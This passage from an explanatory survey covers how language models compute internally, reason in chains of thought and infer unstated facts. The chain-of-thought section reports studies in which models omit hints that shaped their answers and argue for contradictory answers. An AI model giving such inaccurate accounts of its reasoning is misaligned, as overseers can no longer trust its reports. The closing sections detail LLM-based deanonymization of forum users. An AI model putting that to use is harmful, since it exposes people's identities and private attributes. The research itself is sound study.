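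Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's vector at the same or a later position. The matrix J_ℓ gives the average effect of a small change in h_ℓ,t on h_final,t′. Multiplying an internal vector by J_ℓ and then applying the network's normal output step produces a ranked list of words, which don't have to appear in the prompt or the reply.

These words correspond to things the model can report. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" was high on the list just before it answered. When they swapped the vector component for soccer with the one for rugby, the model said it had thought of rugby.

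The same components are also involved in reasoning. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list contained "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues tried this kind of swap on 50 factual questions with one unstated intermediate step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category.

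| Model | Swaps that put the matching answer first |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% |

To test whether the vector for "ant" simply contains a bit of "6", the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the network used the concept of a spider before it had arrived at the number. In a longer example, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in that order as the calculation moved through the layers of Claude Opus 4.5.

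A representation of France should also work in any question about France. Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap, for example from France to China, in questions about capitals, languages and continents, and made similar swaps for months, animals and numbers. The model's top answer was correct for the new item in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words. The network may handle small numbers differently, or the method may not find the right vectors for them.

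The method only finds concepts that correspond to a single token, so a failed swap doesn't mean the answer was recalled. The results come mostly from Anthropic's study of its own models. Outsiders can try the method on open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example.

### Words and their roles

Identifying the concepts a network represents doesn't explain how it keeps track of the relations between them. If a network only added up a vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same sum. In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed multiplying each item's vector by a vector for its role before adding. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), which Smolensky co-authored, tests this solution.

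In a very simple case, A is 1 and C is 3, the role "first" is (1, 0) and the role "second" is (0, 1). "CA" is then 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), while "AC" is (1, 3). The general formula uses a vector fᵢ for each item and a vector rᵢ for its role, multiplies them into a table of numbers, and lets a matrix W and a constant b stretch, rotate and shift the sum:

W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the vectors inside GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, while it did arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three kinds of sentence rewriting. At every layer, they then replaced the model's vectors for the variable part of the input with vectors from the formula. Accuracy fell by no more than 2.36 percentage points on any task. A version of the formula that recorded which words had occurred but gave them all the same role did worse on every task.

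The researchers could also edit the model's internal representation of its input. The model received −2 + 3 × −4, which equals −14. They subtracted the part of the vectors that represented "3" in its position and added the part for "8", which should change the answer to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. In other trials, they moved the adjective "polite" from the tourists in a sentence to the economists, and the model rewrote the sentence accordingly. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

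McCoy and colleagues tested whether networks have a separate code for every word in every position by leaving some combinations out when they fitted the formula. For example, they might fit it without any sentence that had "scientist" as its subject. In most of the networks and language models they tested this way, the formula still predicted the missing combinations well above chance. That would be hard to explain if each combination had its own code.

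Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026) relays Yale's October account of what appears to be this study. McCoy compares the models' grasp of symbolic structure to a pointillist painting, whose dots form a pattern only from a distance. The headline's comparison with humans goes beyond the experiments, which had no human participants. The formula describes how the vectors are organised, but the researchers leave open how the network produces them. They also chose the roles themselves, with a parsing procedure for each task. The results are good evidence against the view that the models hold only a bag of word associations, but a network could still represent a sum in this organised way and then find the answer in something like a lookup table.

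### Arithmetic from narrow rules

Language models seem to do addition partly by lookup. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel routes. One combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits and looks up that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The model combines these results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

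Claude has therefore memorised only part of the answer. A table of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 would need 10,000 entries, while a table of last digits needs only 100. Claude also uses the same entry in other contexts. The "6 plus 9" feature was active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with "9 plus 9", the predicted year became 1998. The reference contains nothing that looks like a sum, so the model must have determined that it needed to add and which numbers to use.

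In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, a 2024 study of several open models, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues identified the neurons that mattered most for simple arithmetic and found that many of them followed narrow rules. One neuron might respond when the result lies in a certain range, and another when a number in the problem leaves a certain remainder after division by a fixed number. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and the correct answer usually ends up with the highest score. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics", distinct from both a general algorithm and memorised answers.

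A bag of heuristics is close to what deflationary accounts of language models predict, and it has the expected weakness that the heuristics only help with numbers they cover, whereas a person who can carry digits can add numbers of any length. But the heuristics are about quantities, and the network combines their results to reach an answer that no single heuristic contains. This is intermediate computation about the subject matter, though it is fragile.

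### Orbits without gravity

A network can also predict well without finding the most general explanation of its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict the positions of simulated planets from their earlier positions, given at regular intervals. Its predictions were accurate even for solar systems it had not encountered. Johannes Kepler could likewise predict planets' positions using ellipses, before Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies and r is the distance between them.

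To test whether the network had learned Newton's account of gravity, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further on a few examples in which the correct output was the force on a planet. If it already used something like forces, those examples should have been enough, but its predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas to fit data derived a nonsensical law of gravity from the predictions, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. The researchers conclude that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics.

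They applied the same idea to Othello. After giving each board position an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, they trained networks on a few labelled games and looked at how they labelled the rest. They repeated this many times and measured two things:

respecting state = P(same label | same board)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same label | different boards)

A network that relied on the board should score high on both, but the networks tended to treat different board positions alike if those positions allowed the same next moves. This qualifies the Othello-GPT result but does not refute it. Li and colleagues showed that the board was present in their network and affected its moves, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested what networks rely on when they learn something new. Legal moves may have carried over because training had rewarded only legal moves.

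The orbit experiment is stronger evidence that the network did not learn the underlying physics than that it used a lookup table, because stored trajectories would not have helped with new solar systems. The experiment also tested a network trained only on coordinates, not a large language model whose training data included physics textbooks. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) says the reason for the failure is still unclear and makes it the paper's central question.

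### A path that next-token training could not find

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan, 2024) describes a simpler failure. The task used a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a centre. The network received the graph's connections in shuffled order, along with the centre and the end point of one arm, and had to write out the path between those two points. A person could do this by working backwards from the end point, since there is only one way to go.

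Transformers trained in the usual way picked the first step at random, so with five arms they were right about a fifth of the time. The cause was a shortcut in the training. When the network learned to predict the third point on the path, for instance, its context already contained the correct second point, so it only needed to find the connection leading on from there. It could get almost every token right this way without using the destination. Only the first step required working out the whole path, and one hard token per example was apparently too little to learn from. The task became easy when the researchers had the network write the path in reverse. Training it to predict the whole path without seeing the correct earlier points also helped in some cases.

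The failure therefore came from what the training taught, and different training could remove it. It does not show that models trained to predict the next token never look ahead, since one model already represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme at the line break. In ordinary text, though, anticipating a rhyme also helps a model predict the earlier words of the line, so training reinforces looking ahead more strongly.

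### Recall, computation and mixtures

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for tasks that don't depend on the reportable concepts. They gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the internal component for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so the network evidently has more than one way to use the same fact.

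In a broader test, they removed the ten strongest components of this kind at each position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. With the largest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell to nearly zero. Performance barely dropped on multiple-choice questions, judging whether a review was positive, and finding an answer in a given passage. It dropped more on translation, summaries and trivia questions without answer options, and Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 normally does. Accuracy on school math problems fell less when the model could write out its working.

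Some of what survived was computation, which can be as automatic as recall. The model still kept track of the length of a line when the researchers altered the reportable numbers, and that task involves the rotating curves described earlier.

The clearest cases of recall are word-for-word quotations of much-repeated text and single facts, such as the sport that Michael Jordan played. Yet Lindsey and colleagues found two routes even to "basketball", one from his name and another from the word "sport" in the question, which favours sports in general. The rhymes, the Othello moves and the answers given after researchers swapped the spider or the state were computed, because the output changed to fit an intermediate value that the researchers had inserted. Addition combines a small memorised table with an estimate, and the model reached "Austin" partly through Texas and partly directly from Dallas.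 Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes in almost every prompt they examined, so models probably usually mix recall and computation. If a model without a search tool recommends a hotel for a light sleeper, it probably recalls the name from memory, but it may have worked out the link between thin walls and poor sleep.

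## Reasoning in text that the model writes and reads back

A model can spread its work on a problem over several forward passes by writing down intermediate results. Each token it writes joins the context, so later passes can read those results and build on them. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. In 2022 they found that models did better on simple logic and maths problems if the prompt contained examples of written-out working, or just an instruction to think step by step. Since 2024, when OpenAI released o1, developers have trained "reasoning models" to write such text without any special prompt. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a survey from July 2026, describes this history and the dispute over what the text does.

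Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop of choosing and appending tokens as a single rule:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

S₀ is the prompt, Sₖ is the context after k tokens, M is the model, and ⊕ means "append". After the prompt, the loop's only outside input is the randomness in sampling, so the formal reading holds for the whole run, however long the chain of thought is.

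### Following a ball through ten swaps

Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the second. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 2 and 5, 3 and 4, 1 and 2, 4 and 5, 2 and 3, 1 and 5, 3 and 4, 2 and 4, and finally 1 and 3.

A model that writes the ball's position after every swap would produce 2, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 1. Each number depends only on the previous number and the next swap. To produce the fifth number, the model uses the 5 it just wrote and the swap "4 and 5" from the prompt, and writes 4.

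A model that has to answer at once must get from the list of swaps to "1" in a single pass. It could follow the ball through one swap per layer. It could also merge neighbouring swaps into combined rearrangements in parallel, reducing the ten swaps to five rearrangements, then three, two and one. A deep network could manage these four rounds, but a thousand swaps would take ten rounds and a million would take twenty, while the number of layers stays the same.

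In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a harder version, in which every step rearranges all five objects. Without written steps, the networks mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing. Even networks with few layers could solve the task when they wrote out the steps.

Li and colleagues also trained networks to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back, to test whether the difference arose because written steps gave the networks more to learn from. These networks did worse than those that read their steps back on every task in which each step depends on the last. Shallow networks trained this way could still add up reasonably long lists of numbers and find the remainder after division by 7, a task that a network can do in parallel.

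### Why one pass runs out of steps

A longer prompt gives the network more vectors to work on at once, but no more layers. Attention lets later positions use vectors from earlier ones, as when Claude prepared a rhyme at the line break. However, a vector at layer 20 can affect only the layers above it, so any series of dependent steps ends at the top layer. The model gets around this limit by writing a token, which enters the next pass at the bottom layer and goes through every layer.

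Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of them are. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed depth, meaning a fixed number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The total number of gates can grow with the input length n, but only as fast as some polynomial, such as n³. A longer input therefore allows more gates but no more sequential steps. TC⁰ still includes some fairly hard problems, such as multiplying long binary numbers.

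Kolaitis and Sengupta's *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) surveys proofs about what transformers can compute. If a transformer has to answer immediately and calculates with numbers of about log n bits, where n is the length of the input, it can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size. The proof replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit and joins the circuits together. Because the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the combined circuit is fixed too.

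Tracking five objects through any number of rearrangements is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹, whose circuit depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Theorists widely believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. The claim that no single pass can solve the cups problem at every length depends on that conjecture.

### What written steps add

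Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much a transformer gains from writing t tokens before it answers:

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME*(t² + n²)

TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps. CoT(t) is the set of problems that a transformer can solve with t intermediate tokens. The asterisk means that the formula omits logarithmic factors.

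To prove the left half, Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, writing one token for each step. A Turing machine has a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which the head moved. The transformer adds up the earlier movements to find where the head is now. It then uses attention to find the last time the head was there, and reads off the symbol written then. The text serves as the machine's memory, although the transformer can only add to it.

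| Tokens before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Any problem that needs a fixed number of internal states, including the cups |
| About n² | Whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

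A very short chain adds little because it has so few possible versions. If the model writes log₂ n binary digits, only n different texts are possible, and a circuit can work through all of them in parallel.

The constructions idealise real transformers in several ways. Attention is shared equally among the highest-scoring positions, a token cannot attend to itself, and the network normalises its vectors in a slightly unusual way. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that ordinary softmax attention can also simulate any Turing machine, provided the chain has no length limit. More importantly, these results concern what a transformer could do with suitable weights. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training may not find such weights, and that polynomially many passes through a large model are probably impractical.

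The theory does not require the intermediate steps to be language. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses networks that run the same layers repeatedly and pass vectors, not words, from one round to the next. These networks can do at least as much as a chain of thought with the same number of steps.

### Training on correct answers

Developers train reasoning models mainly by reinforcement learning. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, a program checks the answer, and the training procedure makes texts that led to correct answers more probable. A widely used version, GRPO, has the model attempt each question several times and gives each attempt a score:

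Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the question. If two out of eight attempts at the cups problem are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempts score +1.73 and the others −0.58. Training then makes every token of the two correct attempts more probable, including the tokens of any wrong step that came before the right answer.

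The basic scheme doesn't penalise length, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that its R1-Zero model wrote longer texts as training went on. DeepSeek presented phrases such as "aha" in these texts as signs of sudden insight. Longer text doesn't reliably mean better answers. In the maze tests of *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 on a low effort setting used 1,096 tokens per solved maze. Gemini 3 Flash used about 14 times as many tokens in total as GPT-5.5 and solved 39 fewer mazes. This comparison is between different models, so it doesn't show that either would do better by writing less.

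### A whiteboard and a memory that lasts ten seconds

Levy and colleagues compare a reasoning model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered, and in each interval they can add only one word to the board, so they have to write down whatever they will need next. The board lets them draw new conclusions, but they can't use it to find out whether a hotel has closed, because nobody else writes on it. A chain of thought on its own therefore doesn't refute the view that the model is passive.

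Someone reading the board afterwards may not see every step. In the cups problem, a network could work through two swaps per pass and write only 5, 5, 4, 3, 1. The symbols may also not have their usual meaning. A network could add 10 to every position before writing it and subtract 10 when reading it back, and the method would work just as well.

Those are possibilities, and Levy and colleagues don't claim that models use this particular code. They suggest that training on ordinary language may make models more likely to use words in their ordinary senses. Omissions, however, are well documented. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%, according to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale*.

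Models also sometimes justify contradictory answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) reports that a model asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X may answer yes both times, with a plausible argument for each. The rate was as high as 13% for some commercial models, but 0.37% for R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning mode on. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such rationales are neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting a model.

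A hint can change the model's answer within a single pass, so the model doesn't need to write the hint down. But one pass can't track a ball through a thousand swaps, so the model has to record the ball's position in the text in some form as it goes. The omitted hints therefore show that a chain of thought is an incomplete explanation, but the model may still rely on it.

### Mazes solved with the wrong working

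Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested whether the content of the working matters. In *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), the group trained networks with half a billion weights from scratch, only on finding paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. They chose this so that a program could check every line of the working, which is nearly impossible with ordinary prose.

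The working came from A*, a search algorithm that always explores the most promising cell next. It picks the cell n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. A cell three steps from the start, and four columns and two rows from the goal, has a value of 3 + 6 = 9. The training examples listed the cells in the order in which A* dealt with them, followed by the path.

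Networks trained on this working did much better than networks trained on paths alone, although they sometimes wrote invalid working before a correct path. The researchers then trained other networks on working that belonged to different mazes. These networks performed about as well, and often better on types of maze that were not in their training data. Reinforcement learning made the paths more accurate without consistently making the working more valid. The length of the working was also largely unrelated to how much computation a maze required.

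Intermediate steps copied from another maze can't teach a network to record useful facts about the maze it is solving, so the extra tokens must have helped in some other way. They may have given the network more positions at which to compute. In 2024, researchers at New York University showed that strings of dots can sometimes replace a readable chain of thought. But identical dots can't carry a result from one pass to the next, so they allow more parallel computation but add no serial steps. This is consistent with an earlier experiment, cited by Li and colleagues, in which a model that wrote dots did no better than one that answered directly.

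In the maze task, the network can also work serially within the answer itself, because each move joins the context before the network chooses the next one, whereas the answer to the cups problem is a single number. The experiment shows that a network can benefit from working whose content is irrelevant, but not that content is irrelevant to every problem.

For larger models, the evidence is mixed. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley. In the study, 30% to 60% of the written steps had minimal effect on the answers to maths questions. Removing half of the steps hardly reduced accuracy, but 40% to 70% of the steps had more than a minimal effect.

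### A "society of thought"

A 2026 study by researchers from Google, the University of Chicago and the Santa Fe Institute found that the style of the text can matter too. The Decoder's *Study finds AI reasoning models generate a "society of thought"* reports that they analysed over 8,000 problems and found that reasoning models often wrote as if several people were arguing. On a chemistry problem, R1 was working with the wrong molecule but corrected the error partway through. DeepSeek-V3, which had not had the same reasoning training, did not check its work and got the answer wrong.

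The researchers then looked inside a smaller version of R1 with 8 billion weights. They found a feature associated with expressions of surprise, realisation or acknowledgement, like an "oh" in reply to another speaker. When they strengthened this feature while the model was writing, accuracy on a maths task rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the model checked its intermediate results more often.

In other experiments, models' text became more conversational even though the models were rewarded only for accuracy. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, a 3-billion-weight model that had first trained on dialogues reached about 38% accuracy, compared with 28% for one that had first trained on monologues.

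The intervention is better evidence than a correlation between dialogue and correct answers. But strengthening a feature changes the network's internal activity as well as its words, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the words. The extra checking alone might explain the whole gain, without a society. The researchers take no position on whether the text represents a discussion between people or one mind imagining a discussion.

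### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 and ten take 1,023. The researchers reported that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain difficulty and that, oddly, the models wrote less on the hardest puzzles. They called this a fundamental scaling limit.

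Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, welcomed the paper in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. He thought the paper showed a weakness he had been describing for years and supported Kambhampati's doubts about chains of thought.

Others blamed the test. Alex Lawsen, an AI researcher, replied that some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that models could run out of room to list every move of a long puzzle. Counting only perfect solutions also magnifies the effect of small error rates. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete a 1,023-move puzzle in 36% of attempts. At 99% per move, it will succeed about once in 29,000 attempts. So a sudden collapse in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the procedure.

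That arithmetic doesn't explain why the models wrote less. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He has an obvious interest, but he also suggested repeating the tests. Tal Linzen's laboratory at New York University had obtained results similar to Apple's. All the researchers Quanta interviewed accepted that failures of earlier models, especially small open ones, may not carry over to the newest. Marcus remains unpersuaded. In *LLM "reasoning" continues to be deeply flawed*, from February 2026, he cites a review from Caltech and Stanford that catalogues many other reasoning failures.

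### Retrieval, computation and an altered step

Kambhampati's own hypothesis is close to the stored-pattern reading. He thinks reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but nearer to pattern matching. On this view, the chain of thought adds text that makes a good answer easier to retrieve, much as people mumble related words to jog their memory. This would explain why irrelevant working can help. He doesn't deny that the models succeed. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's models solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. On his account, a model can get such results by combining familiar kinds of steps, particularly in fields where a program can check the outcome.

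The cup example shows how a model can combine retrieval and computation. A table of answers to every possible list of a hundred swaps would be as impossibly large as Block's tape of conversations. But a table with 50 entries, one for each combination of the ten possible swaps and the five positions, covers every step. A model that looked up each step in this table and wrote down the result would compute an answer it had never stored.

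Researchers can test whether a model works this way by changing what it has written. In the example with ten swaps, suppose they replace the fifth number, 4, with a 2. A model that relies on its text should continue with 3, 3, 4, 2, 2 and answer 2 instead of 1. If it still answers 1, it may have ignored the text, or noticed the error and corrected it. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that reasoning models mostly withstand such changes, but that the changes significantly affect how efficiently they reason. This effect suggests that the models do not ignore the text altogether.

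Outsiders can run these tests only on models whose full chain of thought they can see. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a rewritten summary instead.

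## Inferring facts that the prompt does not state

A language model can state facts about a person or place that are not in the prompt. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a made-up Reddit comment about a nasty intersection where the writer always gets stuck waiting for a hook turn. The comment names no city, but GPT-4 answered that the writer came from Melbourne. A hook turn, which is a right turn started from the left-hand lane, is particularly common in Melbourne. The link between the phrase in the prompt and the city came from the model's weights.

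### How strongly a clue points to Melbourne

Bayes' rule gives the confidence that such a clue justifies:

P(M | h) / P(not M | h) = [P(M) / P(not M)] × [P(h | M) / P(h | not M)]

M means the writer lives in Melbourne, and h means the writer mentions a hook turn. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the odds before the clue. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely someone in Melbourne is to mention a hook turn than someone elsewhere.

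Suppose the prior odds are about 1 to 1,000 and a clue has a likelihood ratio of 2,000. The odds become 2 to 1, so a guess based on the clue would still be wrong about one time in three. If the prior odds were 1 to 100,000, the same guess would be right only about 2% of the time.

A second clue multiplies the odds again if it is independent of the first. Mentions of trams and hook turns are related, because Melbourne has hook turns largely to keep cars off the tram tracks. People who mention hook turns, including visitors, are therefore likely to mention trams too. A mention of trams might be 10 times as likely from someone in Melbourne, but after a mention of hook turns it adds much less than that. A system that counted it in full would raise the odds to 20 to 1 and be overconfident.

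### The limit on what an answer can contain

However good a model is at this, its answer can't carry more information about a fact than the context and the weights together do. This follows from the data-processing inequality:

I(F; A) ≤ I(F; C, W)

F is the fact, A the answer, C the context and W the weights. I, introduced earlier, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality holds because, once the context and weights are fixed, only randomness in the sampling can still affect the answer, and that randomness is independent of the fact. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, cites the same principle for the vectors inside a network, which can't carry more information about something than the network's input does.

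Suppose a receptionist tossed a coin to decide whether a hotel guest gets the quiet room or the one above the bar. If no trace of the result is in the context or the weights, a model will guess the room correctly half the time, however long its chain of thought. If the system phones reception, the reply enters the context and can supply the result. The call gathers new information, whereas inference uses only what the context and weights already contain. A model that infers a great deal could therefore still fit the passive reading.

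The inequality doesn't limit how useful an answer can be. The number 8,633 fully determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so a model that states them adds no information in this sense, but most readers would still learn something.

### Personal details in Reddit comments

Staab and colleagues tested nine models on 520 real Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. The models had to infer up to eight attributes, including age, location, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the attributes, and one of its top three guesses for 95.2%. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). Llama 2 scored 51% with 7 billion weights and 66% with 70 billion.

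The researchers had no verified facts about these users, so they labelled the profiles themselves and kept the 1,066 labels they were fairly sure of. They could see which forum each comment came from, but the models could not. They could also use a search engine for the hardest cases. The scores therefore measure agreement with well-informed human judges, who can also be wrong. The researchers also tested gender predictions on Twitter profiles with known answers. GPT-4 correctly identified the gender of 1,715 of 1,900 authors, or 90%. The best specialised system in a 2018 competition had scored 82%, though on different authors.

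Some answers take more than one step. In one of the paper's made-up examples, the writer's only memory from first grade is of watching the 1969 moon landing. A model has to infer that a first-grader is about six, and then that the writer was born around 1963.

To check whether GPT-4 had recalled the profiles from its training text, Staab and colleagues gave models the beginnings of 720 longer comments and compared their continuations with the originals. They found almost no matches except for text that is common online, such as well-known jokes and web addresses. A model could still have stored the gist of a profile without being able to quote it, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the results.

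They then ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool, which replaced names, places, dates, ages and numbers with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. For the five attributes that the tool covered, the effect varied with how hard the human judges had found each label:

| Difficulty rating | Original comments | Anonymised comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
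| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Removing direct statements lowered accuracy most on the easiest labels, because those labels often depended on such statements. The last row covers only 13 labels, and its drop is a single answer. GPT-4 evidently relied on explicit cues for many of its answers, but it got more than half of its correct answers about location without them.

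### From attributes to a name

Several details that each fit thousands of people may together fit only one. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) distinguishes author profiling, which infers attributes, from authorship attribution, which picks the most likely author from a set of candidates.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) first tested an agent that could search the web. They chose 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and gave the agent descriptions of them with names and other direct identifiers removed. The agent identified 226 users correctly and named the wrong person for 25. Because the agent could search the web, this test measured information gathering as well as inference.

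In another test, the system couldn't search the web and had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A model summarised each profile, software found the 100 most similar candidates, and other models compared the details and chose one or declined. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of its answers were correct, the system found 45.1% of the matches. Similarity search alone found 4.4%, and an older statistical method found 0.1%. All the information was already in the profiles, so the improvement over similarity search came from the models' comparison of details.

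People who link their accounts openly are probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues also suspect that most models' training data includes Hacker News but not LinkedIn profiles. Giving the model more reasoning effort improved the results, which they take as some evidence that memorisation can't fully explain them.

Every account in that test had a match, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Lermen and colleagues therefore calculated what happens when most people have no match:

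precision = πr / (πr + πw + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of people who have a match, r is the rate at which the system matches them correctly, w is the rate at which it matches them wrongly, and f is the rate at which it names someone for a person who has no match. The researchers tested the system on Reddit users whose comments they had split into an earlier and a later profile. They estimated that it could still find 9% of matches at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match.

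That estimate is uncertain because the researchers tested only 5,000 people without a match. To reach 90% precision at such a low base rate, the system could raise only about one false alarm per million such people. A false-alarm rate of one in 5,000 would reduce precision to about 4%.

### Correlation or inference

Statistical inference often relies on correlations, as when a doctor infers measles from a rash. Sceptics who object that all this is correlation rather than inference therefore need to be more specific. Their objection is reasonable if the model looks up a single stored link between a phrase and an answer, without combining evidence.

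Much simpler programs can use such links. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, converted Reddit comments into lists of numbers and found statistically significant signals of legally protected characteristics with methods as basic as logistic regression. A correct guess about a writer is therefore weak evidence that a model is doing anything elaborate. It remains weak evidence even when explicit cues are removed, because the anonymised comments still contain dialect and local expressions, which a model could also have learned to link to places during training.

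A better control uses facts that were in no model's training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) gave five well-known cities random names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5 on thousands of distances and directions between these places and other cities. One example might give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km, which only puts the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second distance narrows this to at most two points, and a third can rule one of them out. They left out all cities within 2,000 km of the renamed city, and added noise so that the model couldn't recognise exact distances from its earlier training.

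The researchers later asked the fine-tuned models which city each invented name stood for, such as Paris for City 50337. With no distances in the context and no chain of thought, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. In multiple-choice questions about local food, where the wrong options came from neighbouring countries, they gave the right food a probability of 57%. The models consistently did better than a baseline, which measured how often they gave the same answers when asked about the other invented names, so they weren't just naming famous cities.

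GPT-3.5 essentially failed when it received up to 200 of the training examples in its context instead of being fine-tuned on them, again without a chain of thought. The fine-tuned model therefore probably combined the evidence in its weights during training, rather than working out the city when someone asked about it.

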